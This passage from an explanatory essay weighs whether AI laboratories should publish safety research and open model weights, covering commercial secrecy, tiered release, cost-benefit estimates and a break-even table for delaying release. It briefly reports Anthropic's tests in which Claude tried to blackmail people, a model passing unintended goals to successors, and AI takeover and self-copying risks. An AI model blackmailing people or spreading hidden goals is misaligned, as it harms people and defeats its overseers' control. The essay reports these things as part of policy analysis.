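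Some researchers worry that laboratories withhold this work for commercial reasons. A reputation for safety can attract customers, and an alarming result can bring hostile press coverage or regulation. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude tried to blackmail people, and the company was criticised in many news articles for behaviour it had disclosed itself. That April, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former DeepMind researchers said the company had become more cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

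Laboratories may also leave results unpublished for innocent reasons, because writing a paper takes time and many results are too minor to publish. Leading laboratories have published important safety research, some of it jointly. Outsiders cannot see what remains unpublished, so nobody knows how much there is or how often laboratories withhold it for commercial reasons.

The comparison with seat belts is weaker for methods that also improve capabilities, because sharing a seat belt design does not make a rival's cars faster. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one such method. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers intended it to make AI follow human wishes, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Sharing a method like this can make rivals' models better behaved, but it can also speed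 up the development of more powerful ones.

Other methods are hard to transfer or risky to publish. Monitoring users works only where somebody hosts the model, so it cannot protect downloaded copies. A paper explaining how to get past safeguards can help attackers as well as developers. Developers could first share such findings privately, as software researchers do with security flaws. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement among leading laboratories to share safety information, but outsiders cannot judge how well it works because the full text is not public.

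Tests for dangerous capabilities and reports of accidents seem the easiest to share, because they show other developers what to guard against without making their models much stronger. But publishing a method does not ensure that anyone uses it. Seat belts needed laws to become widely used, and rival saw makers declined to license SawStop's brake.

### Proposals for deciding what to release

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which more capable models must meet stricter safety conditions before their developers publish the weights. They suggest that some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. DeepMind already gives AlphaFold 3's weights only to approved academics. But one leaked copy could defeat such a restriction.

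A tiered system also needs common standards. Before releasing an open model called gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to do harm, tested it, and concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Comparing each new model with those already available also allows risk to grow in small steps, since every release raises the level of risk that the next developer treats as acceptable. Breit's committee on fission papers had an easier task, because it needed only a few journal editors to apply the same rule.

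Brookings and R Street oppose rules that single out open models. Brookings warns that such rules would favour American companies with closed models at home and leave other countries to lead in open models. R Street prefers voluntary federal guidelines and more investment in checking models for tampering. Binding American rules might not reach foreign developers, though voluntary guidelines would also do little about any developer that ignores them.

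Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the danger is much larger but still hesitates to oppose open release. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates, with what he calls quite a lot of uncertainty, that publishing such weights would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million. Raising the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would cause 30,000 expected deaths, so his total requires a somewhat larger increase or deadlier pandemics.

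Greenblatt still thinks releasing these models would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance of AI taking control from humanity at roughly 30 percent, and believes open weights reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and raising public awareness of AI. If AI might kill all eight billion people, lowering that chance by one in 80,000 would offset 100,000 deaths. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and open weights could also raise the chance by speeding up AI research. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones.

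Greenblatt does not campaign for release, because the expected number of deaths is large and the benefits are uncertain. He thinks open weights would probably become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. The benefits would also shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. In the meantime, he wants developers to remove virology data from training and governments to require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

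*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 note from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raises a related concern about delaying any public release, including release through hosted access. During the delay, the developer can use its new model to build the next one. If the model has goals its developer did not intend, it could pass them on to its successors before outsiders know how capable it is. The note tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows its research and its own use of the model. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but guesses that giving access to a few partners provides few of the benefits of full release.

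An AI developer's advantage could grow during a delay in release, because it could use its models to help build better ones. The medical cases offer little guidance on this. Keeping the forceps secret gave the Chamberlens an advantage over other practitioners, but that advantage stayed steady because the forceps did not help them invent a better instrument.

Others want governments to prepare for capabilities that will spread anyway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an early case for this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restrictions delay wide availability by a few months at most. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which governments can track, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Governments would therefore need increasingly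 intrusive controls on publication, and even on hosted access, to keep a capability from spreading.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They would prefer to invest in resilience, which includes helping hospitals, schools and power companies find their weaknesses and making dangerous biological materials harder to buy. They point out that automated tools have long outperformed people at finding software flaws, and that defenders benefited because the tools were freely available.

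Mining history supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case, since explosion deaths fell to almost zero only after mines improved ventilation as well as lamps. But they acknowledge that governments have been slow to do defensive work, and that limiting access might help in the short run. A restriction of a few months is most useful when somebody has already planned and funded that work.

### A break-even calculation

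Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model would save 1,000 lives a month, but misuse could cause a disaster that kills a million people. If release were delayed by six months, 6,000 people would die whom the model could have saved. The delay is therefore justified only if it lowers the chance that the disaster ever happens by more than 0.6 percentage points (6,000 ÷ 1,000,000), for example from 2 percent to below 1.4 percent. Postponing the disaster by six months would not be enough.

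The result changes if a rival releases an equally capable open model after two months. Defenders then have only two months to prepare before attackers get the capability. In the table below, each month of preparation lowers the chance of disaster by 0.15 percentage points, which prevents 1,500 deaths on average.

| Situation | Lives lost to the delay | Expected deaths prevented | Net effect of the delay |
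|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, six-month delay | 6,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 lives saved |
| Rival's model replaces all the lost benefits after two months | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 lives saved |
| Rival's model helps attackers, but patients still wait six months | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 lives lost |

In the second situation, the delay causes fewer deaths, so it only has to lower the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. The third situation could arise if hospitals had approved only the original developer's model. The developer would still need to lower the chance of disaster by 0.6 points, but would have only two months to do so. The developer should end the restriction when the rival releases its model, because continuing it for the last four months would cause 4,000 deaths and prevent none.

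Preparation may not progress at a steady rate. If the main defence takes three months to build, a two-month head start may prevent nothing. But if defenders achieve 0.7 of the 0.9 points in the first two months, delaying release for the remaining four months prevents only 2,000 deaths and leads to 4,000 others. The developer should then release the model after two months, even if it has no rivals.

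The developer can also reduce the number of deaths caused by the delay by giving approved hospitals hosted access. If that preserves 80 percent of the benefits, six months of restriction lead to 1,200 deaths instead of 6,000. The restriction then has to lower the chance of disaster by only 0.12 percentage points.
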